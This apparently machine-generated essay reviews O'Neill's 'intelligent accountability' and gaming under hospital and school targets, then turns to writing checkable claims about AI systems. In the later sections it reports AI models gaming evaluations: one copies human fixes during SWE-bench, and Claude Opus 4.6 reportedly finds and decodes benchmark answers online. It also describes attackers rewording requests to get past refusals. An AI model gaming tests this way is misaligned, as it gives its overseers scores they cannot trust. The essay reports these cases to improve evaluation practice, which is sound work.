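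League tables have the opposite problem. Anyone can read them, but they reward schools for steering pupils into easy subjects. Even their value as information is doubtful, because they are simple only if all As are treated as equal. A clearer example would be an accurate, readable report on the only hospital in a remote town. Patients would know what to expect, but if they had nowhere else to go and no official acted on the report, the hospital would have little reason to improve.

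O'Neill rejects the easy option of giving audit to the professionals and public relations to everyone else. She also says that research into whether particular systems make institutions more trustworthy would be far more useful than surveys of trust, and far harder to do. Two studies of British public services come fairly close to that kind of research. Both make use of a period when England ranked its hospitals and schools and its neighbours did not.

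### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the Department of Health published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS organisation in England, summarising its performance on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public shaming and were more likely to be sacked. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also assessed performance but did not name and shame hospitals or tie direct rewards and sanctions to the results, which makes them a natural comparison.

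Reported performance in England improved a great deal. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, although more people were using the departments. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target began to count towards the star ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of patients on the lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

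Bevan and Hood then asked how much of this was real. They point out that control by targets assumes that the measured part of the work can stand for the whole and that managers will do little gaming, which includes "hitting the target and missing the point". They cite a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which shows that if a score leaves out important parts of a job, neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion. They add that O'Neill makes a similar argument in different language.

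If an eye clinic has 100 appointments a week and a target that covers only new patients, its manager can improve the clinic's score by moving 20 appointments from follow-ups to new patients. The score won't show the harm to existing patients. In a similar real case, a major English hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Twenty-five patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think that is probably an underestimate.

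There was plenty of other gaming:

- In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they could be sure of seeing them within four hours of letting them in.
- A rule said that emergency patients must get a bed within 12 hours, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and call them beds.
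- Auditors who made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three and reporting errors at 19.

Not every manager behaved like this. St George's in London twice drew attention to its own bad results in heart and lung transplants, and suspended the work on its own initiative. But Bevan and Hood fear that honest managers in such a regime learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and start to game the targets too.

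The gains were probably real but overstated. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of emergency patients leaving within four hours. In a survey, only 77% of patients said they had, though that was up from 69% two years earlier. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, had "no doubt" that targets and terror worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

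O'Neill's argument needs some repair in the light of this. In 2005 she traced perverse incentives to bogus numbers, but minutes are a genuine unit and managers gamed them anyway. The trouble came from attaching heavy penalties to one part of the work. The targets also got many patients treated sooner, which matters to someone facing a year on a waiting list. Bevan and Hood suggest keeping targets but making the checks less predictable and visiting hospitals in person. They also suggest more and better auditing of the data, most of which came from the organisations being assessed.

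### What happened when Wales abolished league tables

The Welsh study is harder to reconcile with O'Neill's argument. From 1992, the government published league tables of secondary schools in both England and Wales. In July 2001 the new Welsh government announced that it would stop publishing them, while England continued. Their school systems were otherwise almost the same, with common exams and similar inspections. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, used the split to estimate the tables' effects.

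Burgess and colleagues compared changes in scores instead of levels. If average scores rose by 3 points in Wales and by 5 in England, for example, the estimated effect of abolition would be 3 − 5 = −2 points. This method removes any fixed difference between the countries and any trend they shared. They compared pupils who took their GCSEs in 2000 and 2001 with those who took them from 2004 to 2008. They allowed for pupils' attainment at 14, poverty and school spending, and matched Welsh schools with similar English ones.

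Burgess and colleagues found that abolishing the tables lowered the average Welsh pupil's results by 1.92 GCSE grades, about the same as doing one grade worse in each of two subjects. The share of pupils with at least five good passes fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to England. They say this is as large as optimistic estimates of the gain from cutting class sizes by about 30%. Schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect, and the poorest schools fell behind the most. The tables do not seem to have made schools more socially segregated, which critics had feared.

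O'Neill could object that the researchers measured the damage in GCSE points, the kind of number she rejects. They anticipated part of this objection. The newspapers ranked schools by the share of pupils with five good passes, so schools that were merely gaming the tables should have raised that share much more than their average points. The two effects were about the same size, which is good evidence that English schools were not simply pushing pupils over the five-pass threshold. The schools may still have steered pupils into easier subjects, which would raise both numbers, and the data don't measure whether Welsh pupils learned more of what exams leave out. The estimated effect also shrank, from 3.88 grades in 2006 to 2.03 in 2008.

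Even so, O'Neill can't dismiss the result, because she says herself that exam results decide people's life chances, and the pupils who lost most were at the poorest schools. Her better reply is that Wales did not try her alternative. It removed the public ranking and left the rest of the system much as it was.

The wider evidence on schools is less dramatic. Coe and Heller Sahlgren, in *Incentives and ignorance in qualifications, assessment, and accountability*, call the Welsh case the best direct evidence on the impact of league tables in England. They also cite a review of American studies in which accountability raised attainment by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, a small gain, though none of those studies looked for side effects. In Texas, schools at risk of a "low-performing" label raised their pupils' results, and those pupils earned about 1% more at 25. At schools that were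 not at risk, ratings had no overall benefit, and the weakest pupils later earned less. British ministers have cited international test data as proof that robust accountability is essential, but according to Coe and Heller Sahlgren, the report on those data says almost the opposite.

Targets and tables often improve what they measure, sometimes by a useful amount, so it is wrong to say that they generally make services worse. But they can seriously harm whatever the score leaves out.

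### The argument from falling trust

O'Neill also argues from opinion polls. In 2002 she proposed to judge the accountability revolution by its own standards, and observed that reports of mistrust had grown while controls were tightening. By 2009 she was putting this more strongly, saying that anyone who saw that pattern elsewhere would assume "we've got the wrong remedy".

The claim that accountability reduced trust is the weakest part of O'Neill's case because it relies on polls she doubts, and if those polls can't establish that trust fell, they can't establish why. Even in the Reith Lectures, she noted that people who say they mistrust the police still call them when trouble threatens.

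Even if trust did fall, scandals could have caused both the mistrust and the extra checks, just as illness makes people both feel bad and take medicine. O'Neill has no comparison like the one between Wales and England, so we can't tell what would have happened to trust without the audits. And an audit that exposes a dangerous hospital ought to reduce trust in it.

The 2002 version has some force against politicians who promised that targets would restore public confidence. O'Neill's 2005 talk also gives a plausible reason why targets might not do so. Exam scoring had become so complicated that even teachers could not judge it, and people have reason to be wary of a system they can't follow. But that reason is about whether people can understand the system, and it would hold whatever the polls showed.

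### Intelligent accountability in full

O'Neill does not want to go back to simply trusting professionals. She keeps the demand for an account and changes who judges it and how. Her lectures of 2002 and 2005 together give the proposal these parts:

1. An institution has some room to govern itself in a way that suits its particular task.
2. It does so within a framework of financial and other reporting, which need not be wholly standardised or relentlessly detailed. Numbers are welcome where there is something to count, such as pupils or money.
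3. It gives an account of what it has done, including its failures, to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence.
4. Those people are independent of the institution, and they form a judgement of the work itself instead of checking it against a stock set of indicators.
5. They report what they find in terms that the intended audience can understand and use.

In a primary school, for example, the teachers might decide how to teach reading. The school would still publish its accounts. If a third of its 11-year-olds read badly, the school would have to explain why to experienced outsiders, who would sit in on lessons, listen to children read and write a report that a parent could read in ten minutes.

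O'Neill thinks exams could provide a good basis for intelligent accountability. Examiners know the subject well enough to judge the work, are independent enough to judge it objectively, and can tell different audiences what they found. She dislikes how others use the grades afterwards.

School inspection is already much like O'Neill's proposal, and England has had a national inspectorate, Ofsted, since 1992. She regards its reports as different from league tables, though perhaps less informative than they might be. So she is partly asking for more of something that already exists, and it isn't obvious that more would help. Ozsezer-Kurnuc and Bates (2025), in *Deconstructing the rationalities and epistemologies of school accountability in England*, describe the evidence that inspection improves schools as inconclusive, partly because schools put on a show for the inspectors. But Bevan and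 Hood cite research on nursing homes in America and Australia, where inspectors rarely finish a visit without a useful tip-off from a member of staff, which they couldn't get from performance figures.

### What O'Neill leaves open

In the 2009 lecture O'Neill said she would not discuss how to improve accountability, because the answer would differ from one field to another. That is reasonable for a short lecture, but she does not say who appoints or pays the independent judges, what should follow from a bad report, or what to do when two competent judges disagree. Someone would also need to check the judges. Expert judgement is also expensive, whereas a league table costs little to produce once the exams are over.

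Deciding how much freedom to give institutions is particularly difficult. The Welsh results suggest that strong schools do well with or without public pressure and that weak ones may need it, so giving every institution the same freedom may be a mistake. The English star ratings came with a scheme of "earned autonomy", under which high performers got lighter inspection. But identifying high performers requires measuring performance, which brings back the problems with indicators.

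Politicians took up O'Neill's phrase before anyone had filled in these details. The Centre for Educational Sociology at Edinburgh notes that Scottish policymakers were promising "tough, intelligent accountability" by 2004. A 2016 English policy paper also used the phrase and, Ozsezer-Kurnuc and Bates report, called for "fair, intelligent, reliable and carefully-balanced measures". The paper applied "intelligent" to the measures, whereas O'Neill wanted intelligent judges.

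Ozsezer-Kurnuc and Bates use the political scientist Andreas Schedler's distinction between answerability, the duty to inform people about your decisions and justify them, and enforcement, which is reward and punishment. They argue that England relies far too heavily on enforcement and punishes schools for low results as though these were misconduct, while the ministers whose policies helped to produce the results escape punishment. Their argument adds a principle, missing from O'Neill's definition, for deciding what to hold people accountable for. A head teacher, for example, should have to answer for decisions that were really the head's to make.

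Other proposals are more practical. An article in Tes, *Schools should not have to pick between the interests of their pupils*, recommends that schools review their own work and have peers from elsewhere check their conclusions. Peers would be well informed, but head teachers may not be very independent if they expect the school they are checking to check theirs next year.

Coe and Heller Sahlgren think O'Neill may well be right that no indicator is perfect, but that designers could improve on the present ones. They would ask whether schools could raise their score on a measure without really improving, and whether the measure leaves out important results. They also suggest a way to assess coursework, which teachers know best but have a motive to mark generously. External exams would fix the total marks available to each school, and teachers would divide them among pupils, so a teacher could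 raise one pupil's mark only by lowering another's. Examiners would also visit and ask some pupils to repeat the work in front of them.

Oxford University and the University of Bergen ran a project on the features of intelligent accountability, with symposia in 2017 and 2018 that compared experience in six countries. The OECD's *Means, Ends and Meaning in Accountability for Strategic Education Governance* (2019) found that education systems had still not widely adopted any systematic way of improving accountability.

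Critics of school data usually argue about which measures to use and how to design them. In *The politics of accountability*, Ozga (2019) says that this hides the lack of a more basic debate about power and what public education is for. A version of this criticism applies to O'Neill, because her independent judges need some idea of what makes a school good before they can judge one, and she says little about who should supply it.

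Experiments could settle some of the practical questions. Coe and Heller Sahlgren propose randomly assigning schools to different kinds of accountability, some with published scores and direct penalties, others with confidential results and professional judgement, to see which works best. Burgess and colleagues could only compare having league tables with not having them. A randomised trial could compare league tables with O'Neill's alternative, provided it also measured some of what exam results leave out.

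## Stating a claim about an AI system so that others can check it

Independent judges can assess a claim only if it is definite enough to turn out false. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, has worked out much of what this means for algorithms. In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (Spiegelhalter, 2018), a talk at a large AI research conference, he took up O'Neill's aim of demonstrating trustworthiness and distinguished claims about an algorithm from claims by the algorithm.

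A developer who says that an AI scribe gets 98% of doses right is making a claim about the scribe. When the scribe writes "50 mg, high confidence" in a draft note, that is a claim by the scribe, at least in the sense that the doctor will read it as a statement of fact. The developer's claim can be accurate even if many of the scribe's are not. Spiegelhalter gives the example of a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that was right 64% of the time overall. It was right less than half the time when it diagnosed appendicitis, but 82% of the time when it diagnosed "non-specific abdominal pain". A doctor who knew only the overall figure would have trusted the program too much about appendicitis and too little about non-specific pain.

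A system that attaches probabilities to its answers is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right. If a scribe marks 200 doses as 95% certain, about 190 should be correct. Buyers can't assume that a system is well calibrated. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that, in tests of 14 leading models, most AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) could not distinguish the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail. A count of how often the scribe's "high confidence" doses were right would itself be a claim about the scribe, so the rest of this section deals mainly with claims about systems.

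### Four phases of testing

*Should We Trust Algorithms?* (Spiegelhalter, 2020) proposes evaluating algorithms in four phases, as companies do with new drugs. TWIML's *Making Algorithms Trustworthy with David Spiegelhalter*, the notes to a podcast interview, credits O'Neill with inspiring the phases. The slides cite a 1994 paper on medical computing by Stead and colleagues, so O'Neill probably supplied the aim more than the four phases themselves. The last column below applies the phases to the scribe.

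| Phase | Drug | Algorithm | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First safety tests in people | Performance on test cases | Count the errors in notes from recorded consultations |
| 2 | Small studies of whether it works and how best to use it | Comparison with humans and tests with users | Doctors and the scribe write notes from the same recordings, and other doctors mark them blind |
| 3 | Randomised trial against the existing treatment | Controlled trial of its impact | Some clinics get the scribe and others don't, and researchers compare what happens to patients |
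| 4 | Surveillance for long-term side effects | Monitoring in routine use | Staff log corrections and near misses, especially after the model changes |

Even the first phase can mislead. Spiegelhalter trained several algorithms to predict who survived the Titanic, using 70% of a list of 1,309 passengers, and tested them on the rest. A simple decision tree performed best. But when he resampled the test passengers thousands of times and ranked the algorithms on each sample, the tree came first in only 63% of the rankings. An ordinary leaderboard would have listed the tree first without showing this uncertainty.

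In the second phase, the result depends as much on the people in the comparison as on the machine. When researchers evaluated Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s, judges found more than 30% of its recommendations unacceptable, and more than 30% of the human doctors' recommendations too. In 2018 the company Babylon published a comparison of its diagnostic system with doctors. Critics in the *Lancet* complained that the cases were selected, that one doctor's poor performance had influenced the result, and that there was no statistical testing.

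The abdominal pain program shows why the third phase is worth doing. Over 29 months, 40 junior doctors in emergency care saw more than 5,000 patients under one of four arrangements: usual practice, a form that made them record an initial diagnosis, the form and the program, or both with feedback on their performance. The program was clumsy, its result arrived in time in only 39% of cases, and it very rarely corrected a wrong diagnosis. Yet among patients with non-specific pain, admissions and operations fell by more than 45%. Spiegelhalter attributes this to the forms and the computer encouraging junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis. Nobody could have predicted this benefit from the 64%, and an accurate program could just as easily fail to improve care if doctors ignored it.

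Phase four reveals problems that the earlier phases missed. Spiegelhalter's own team adapted a calculator that tells people the "age" of their heart, and 2.9 million people used it in three days. Many complained that it ignored exercise, which was missing from the medical records it was based on, so the team decided to add exercise to the calculator.

Most figures that developers publish about general-purpose models come from phase one, and some come from phase two. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines field testing, which is similar to phase three, as finding out what happens when human testers interact with an application in realistic settings. In March 2026, NIST published a report on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. Because a developer knows so little about where people use its model, each use needs its own third phase, and the deployer has to take part.

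The comparison with drugs is weakest when it comes to change, because an approved pill stays the same while a developer may replace a model within months. Rerunning a two-year trial for every version would be impractical. A hospital could reasonably repeat the first phase and a small part of the second for each new version, keep monitoring throughout, and run another trial only if those tests or the monitoring showed a real difference.

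### The parts of a checkable claim

O'Neill thinks disclosure alone is not enough. In Spiegelhalter's summary, information should be accessible, intelligible, useable and assessable. For an outsider to assess a claim about an AI system, it needs seven parts:

1. Which system it covers, including the version and the interface through which people reach it.
2. Which use it covers, and by whom.
3. What the result was, and what to compare it with.
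4. How uncertain the result is.
5. When the claim lapses.
6. Who stands behind it.
7. What finding would refute it.

The last part is important, but it is the part people most often leave out. Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet numerical limits on exhaust gases, so when researchers at West Virginia University drove some on ordinary roads and measured far more than the limits allowed, everyone could see that something was wrong. If the company had only needed to say that its engines were "clean", it could have argued for years about what the measurements meant.

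### Rewriting "our model refuses 99% of dangerous requests"

Suppose a developer makes this claim about a model, M. The claim lacks almost every part it should have except a number, which makes it sound precise.

The developer should first say which version and configuration of M it tested. A typical product combines a model with filters and standing instructions from whoever deploys it, and any of these can change how often the product refuses requests. "M version 4.1, through the developer interface, with standard safeguards on" is a much better description than "our model".

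"Dangerous requests" could mean anything from questions about picking locks to questions about nerve agents. Suppose the testers used 1,000 undisguised, single-message requests in English for help with making chemical weapons. That is a respectable test, but it doesn't cover someone who spends an hour leading the model towards the same information.

A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the claim should include the refusal rate for harmless requests. It should also include a comparison, perhaps with the previous version on the same prompts. Developers often use another AI model to decide which replies count as refusals. If that model overlooks a third of the harmful replies, the 10 failures it counted were really 15. In its guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises checking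 automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

With the remaining parts added, the claim might read:

> On 3 November, M 4.1 refused 990 of 1,000 undisguised English requests for help making chemical weapons. We tested it through the developer interface with standard safeguards on. M 4.0 refused 960 of the same requests. We estimate that M 4.1 fails to refuse 0.54% to 1.83% of requests like these. It also refused 30 of 1,000 harmless chemistry questions. This statement expires on 3 May, or earlier if we change the model or its safeguards. Our head of safety has signed it, and we will withdraw it if M 4.1 fails to refuse 29 or more of 1,000 new weapons requests written to the same specification.

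This version is longer and less impressive than the slogan, but an outsider can test it. It also includes both claims (the figures) and a commitment (the promise to withdraw them), which O'Neill treats as separate things.

### How many failures to expect

The observed failure rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A different set of 1,000 prompts of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different number, and a confidence interval shows how far off the first number could be. The Wilson interval suits rare events well. If p is the observed rate and n the number of prompts, it contains every true rate r that satisfies

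|p − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

The interval contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. The 1.96 gives 95% confidence, meaning that if the developer drew many fresh samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the limits are 0.54% and 1.83%.

If people send the model 1,000 dangerous requests a day, it will fail about 5 to 18 times on an average day. The size of the test matters a great deal here, even though "99%" looks the same in every row:

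| Failures in the test | 95% interval | Failures per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.18% to 5.45% | 2 to 54 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 0.54% to 1.83% | 5 to 18 |
| 100 in 10,000 | 0.82% to 1.21% | 8 to 12 |

The figure of 29 in the promise to withdraw comes from the same formula. With 29 failures in 1,000, the interval would start at 2.03%, so the result would clearly contradict an estimate of less than 2%. With 28 failures, it would start just under 2%. Choosing this figure before the second test stops the developer from explaining away a bad result.

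Spiegelhalter says his group's research found that people did not lose trust in a source that was confidently open about its uncertainty. This is relevant to developers, who sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make them less credible.

This holds only if real requests resemble the test prompts. Suppose a tenth of real requests use a disguise that the testers never tried, and the model fails on 20% of those. The overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, or 29 failures a day, well above the top of the interval. Testing more prompts of the old kind would narrow the interval but would not bring it closer to 29. The interval is also too narrow if the developer made its 1,000 prompts by rewording 50 basic requests, because rewordings of the same request tend to fail together.

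Two quite different models can also have the same 1% failure rate. One might fail every time on the same 10 prompts and never on the others, while another might fail a tenth of the time on each of 100 prompts, which also gives about 10 failures. The Princeton researchers point out that developers can target repairs at a fixed set of failures but not at unpredictable ones. The second model is also easier to abuse, since a person who sends one of its weak prompts ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The researchers recommend running each task several times, and they used five runs. They add that failures differ enormously in severity, which a rate can't show. A reply that repeats an encyclopedia entry and one that solves a chemist's hardest problem each count as one failure.

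### Zero failures and determined attackers

Even if the model had refused all 1,000 requests, the test would not show that it refuses 100% of such requests. By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after zero failures in n independent trials is about 3/n. This limit is the true rate r at which the chance of seeing no failures is 5%. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 1,000 prompts the limit is 0.3%, or up to 3 failures a day in the example. To support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000 requests, the developer would need about 300,000 prompts without a failure.

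Neither calculation works against people who are trying to beat the system, because both treat requests as random draws from a fixed collection, but an attacker chooses what to send and learns from each refusal. Even someone who simply tried 100 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A clever attacker does better, and one who finds a wording that works can reuse it and post it online. The failure rate for that request may then quickly jump from 1% to nearly 100%.

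A more useful claim about attackers would state how much effort it took to break the safeguards: how many skilled people tried, for how long, with what access, and what they managed to extract. That claim can go out of date very quickly, so its lapse date matters more than usual.

### The election test and the disputed interface

Seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics in an October 2026 test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into other products. The nonprofit says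 it got similar results on the web interface.

Meta made this objection to an earlier test, in which four of five chatbots wrongly said that voter registration in Nevada would close weeks before Election Day. It called the findings "meaningless" because the test did not mirror what users typically experience (Fortune, 2024).

Meta's word is too strong. A local newspaper that builds a voting guide on the developer interface gives its readers what the testers measured, so the result matters a good deal to them. But Anthropic's point is fair in principle, because "Claude gets a third of voting questions wrong" could be true of one interface and false of another. Someone could settle this by putting the same 300 questions to the same version of Claude through both interfaces on the same day. If the error rates were 33% and 31%, Anthropic's explanation would fail, but if they were 33% and 8%,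 the nonprofit and Anthropic would each have been right about a different product. The claim also needs a date, because a chatbot's answer about a deadline can be right in September and wrong in October after a court ruling.

A separate 2026 dataset from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, has 400 responses per model to prompts about ten US states. That is enough to estimate a model's overall error rate fairly closely. If a model got 40 of the 400 wrong, the interval would be about 7% to 13%. But if the prompts were spread evenly, each state would have only 40 responses, and 4 wrong answers would give an interval of about 4% to 23%. That is too wide for a voter in Arizona to learn much from the Arizona figure.

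### A claim from a real system card

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its o3 model included a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at a skill that might help someone make a biological weapon.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared this card and two others with a published reporting standard. OpenAI supplied several of the seven parts. It named the models, described the task, gave a result and compared it with o1 and human experts. It also said the questions were multiple-choice with a single right answer. It did not give a confidence interval for the score or say what finding would change its conclusion.

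The format mattered. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling and could no longer show a difference. OpenAI had said nothing false, but a reader without specialist knowledge of the test could not have known how little the tie meant. The company did better with another test in the same card, where it clearly explained that it had changed multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

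The other two cards had different gaps. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the virology test but no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to all six of its chemical and biological tests, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the humans had taken the harder version of the virology test. This result is rather alarming, and the original chart didn't show it. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons for Claude Opus 4 but didn't show an example, so a reader couldn't tell whether they tested knowledge of simple facts or planning.

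### Reporting standards in 2025 and 2026

Reed and colleagues applied a standard called STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk include the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, the uncertainty, a human baseline and "falsification" conditions, which are the findings that would overturn the developer's conclusion. Where details are too dangerous to publish, developers can show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM covers most of the seven parts above but has no criterion for when a claim lapses.

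No card met the criterion on falsification. Together, the three cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but any single test usually met far fewer. The best-reported tests in the o3 and Claude cards met 11 at least partly, and the best in the Gemini card met 5. The companies published these cards before STREAM existed, and the cards were among the most detailed of their time. The three people who marked the cards had all helped to write the standard, although they sent their marks to the companies for comment.

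Later in 2025, *EvalCards*, by Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, proposed short summaries of test results for general-purpose models. It identified reproducibility, accessibility and accountability as the main weaknesses of existing reports.

The 2026 documents are broader and deal more with how to run a test. In January NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft is voluntary and written mainly for technical staff, with sections on choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft recommends that evaluators report "qualified claims". The Princeton researchers want those claims to include a warning that a single run can't establish that a system is reliable. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability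 barely improved, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable version is also more reliable. In February NIST published a statistical method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and demonstrated it on 22 models.

In July the International Network, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU, built on the NIST draft with guidance for outside evaluators. Under this guidance, evaluators should define exactly what they are measuring before they start and state what they have left out. But its scope excludes interpreting results and testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so it doesn't help an evaluator with the claim about 99%. STREAM is narrower, but it covers the whole argument, including the conclusion that the developer wants readers to accept.

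Better guidance has not yet produced much better reporting. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test, such as a setting or the form of the prompt. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported, outsiders gave these details 16.6% of the time and developers never did. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported, so there was no second party's figure to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

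O'Neill would probably sympathise with these projects but worry about how they will be used. Reuel and colleagues score how complete each benchmark's documentation is, and the median score is 10.7%. If buyers start to compare such scores, developers will have a reason to fill in every field, including those that nobody needs. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a developer could get full marks for a well-reported but bad test.

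### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. It explains how the evidence supports the conclusion, which even a perfect set of reports would leave the reader to work out. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

The main claim about the scribe might be that it is safe for drafting notes in this hospital's outpatient clinics, provided a doctor reads every draft. The argument could rest on three smaller claims: the scribe gets a dose wrong in no more than 1 note in 500, doctors catch 9 out of 10 of those errors, and the hospital will notice within a week if either figure gets worse. The evidence for these claims would come from phases two, three and four, respectively. At 400 notes a day, the first two claims imply at most 400 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 0.08 wrong doses a day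 in the final records, or about one every twelve or thirteen days. The hospital can then discuss whether that rate is acceptable and how it compares with the rate in notes that doctors type themselves.

Setting the argument out like this also shows where it is weakest. If tired doctors catch only half the errors, the rate rises to two wrong doses every five days, even though the scribe hasn't changed. The doctors may also be worst at spotting the errors the scribe is most likely to make, because "fifteen" looks like a sensible dose.

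A developer can make a safety case for a general-purpose model in a similar way. It might argue that the model can't help much with a chemical weapon, or that the model could help but its safeguards will prevent it. The refusal rate supports only the second argument, and only for people who don't try very hard to get around the safeguards. The virology score is relevant to the first argument, but the tie between o3 and o1 would have been weak support for it.

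People may write a safety case to justify a conclusion they have already accepted. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had missed the hazard. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and had treated the document as a formality.

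## Choosing evidence that measures the right thing

A developer can state a claim with all seven parts and still have measured the wrong thing. Suppose two AI scribes each get 98% of words right, which means 20 errors in a consultation of 1,000 words. The first scribe's errors are all dropped "ums" and repeated words. The second makes 19 such errors and also writes "fifty" where the doctor said "fifteen", which puts the patient in danger but lowers the score no more than a dropped "um" does.

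Benchmark scores, safety scores and rankings of AI companies are performance indicators, like school league tables. O'Neill's objections to exam points suggest asking whether each indicator has a real unit, what it stands in for and what it rewards. Even a real unit can be the wrong one. Anyone can count words, for example, but words are the wrong unit for a hospital that cares about doses.

| Indicator | What it counts | What it stands in for | What it rewards |
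|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words a scribe gets right | Words | Safe notes | Getting common words right |
| Score on medical exam questions | Questions, easy or hard | Clinical knowledge | Training on similar questions |
| Public votes between two chatbots' answers | Votes | Usefulness | Answers that please at first sight |
| A company's overall safety grade | Nothing countable | Care about risk | Publishing what the graders read |

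### When the model has seen the answers

Developers train their models on text from the internet, which can include benchmark questions with their answers. A model may then recall an answer without being able to solve a similar problem. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions on its own, but its training data contained 200 of them with answers. It gets those 200 right from memory and solves 480 of the other 800, so it scores 68%. It will rank above a model that can solve 65% on its own and never saw the questions.

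A model that can use a computer may find the answers during the test. NIST calls this "solution contamination", meaning that the model uses information it would not have in the real setting. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, but the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the human repair in the project's history. Excluding those answers lowers the score to about 61%, though the model might have solved some of those problems without looking up the repair.

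Hiding a benchmark's answers does not always stop a model from finding them. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Anthropic found in March that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them.

### Reporting the best of many tries

On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, members of the public type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers convert the votes into scores. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads another by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, so a model with a 17-point lead should win about 52%.

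In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that the organisers let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

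Every score depends partly on luck, because different voters would have given a slightly different result. A developer that picks the highest of several scores therefore tends to pick one that luck has raised. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, which implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 10. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest score among 2 identical copies of a model exceeds its true score by an average of 0.56 standard errors. The average excess rises to 1.54 standard errors with 10 copies and about 2 with 27. A developer could therefore expect to gain about 20 points by entering the same model 27 times and keeping the best score, which is more than the gap that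 contained four rivals.

Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so its best score may partly have reflected a better model. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. A developer has to choose between its candidates somehow, and choosing the one people like best is not dishonest. The fault is in publishing the score that decided the choice. Collecting fresh votes for the winner and publishing only those would remove most of the luck from the published score.

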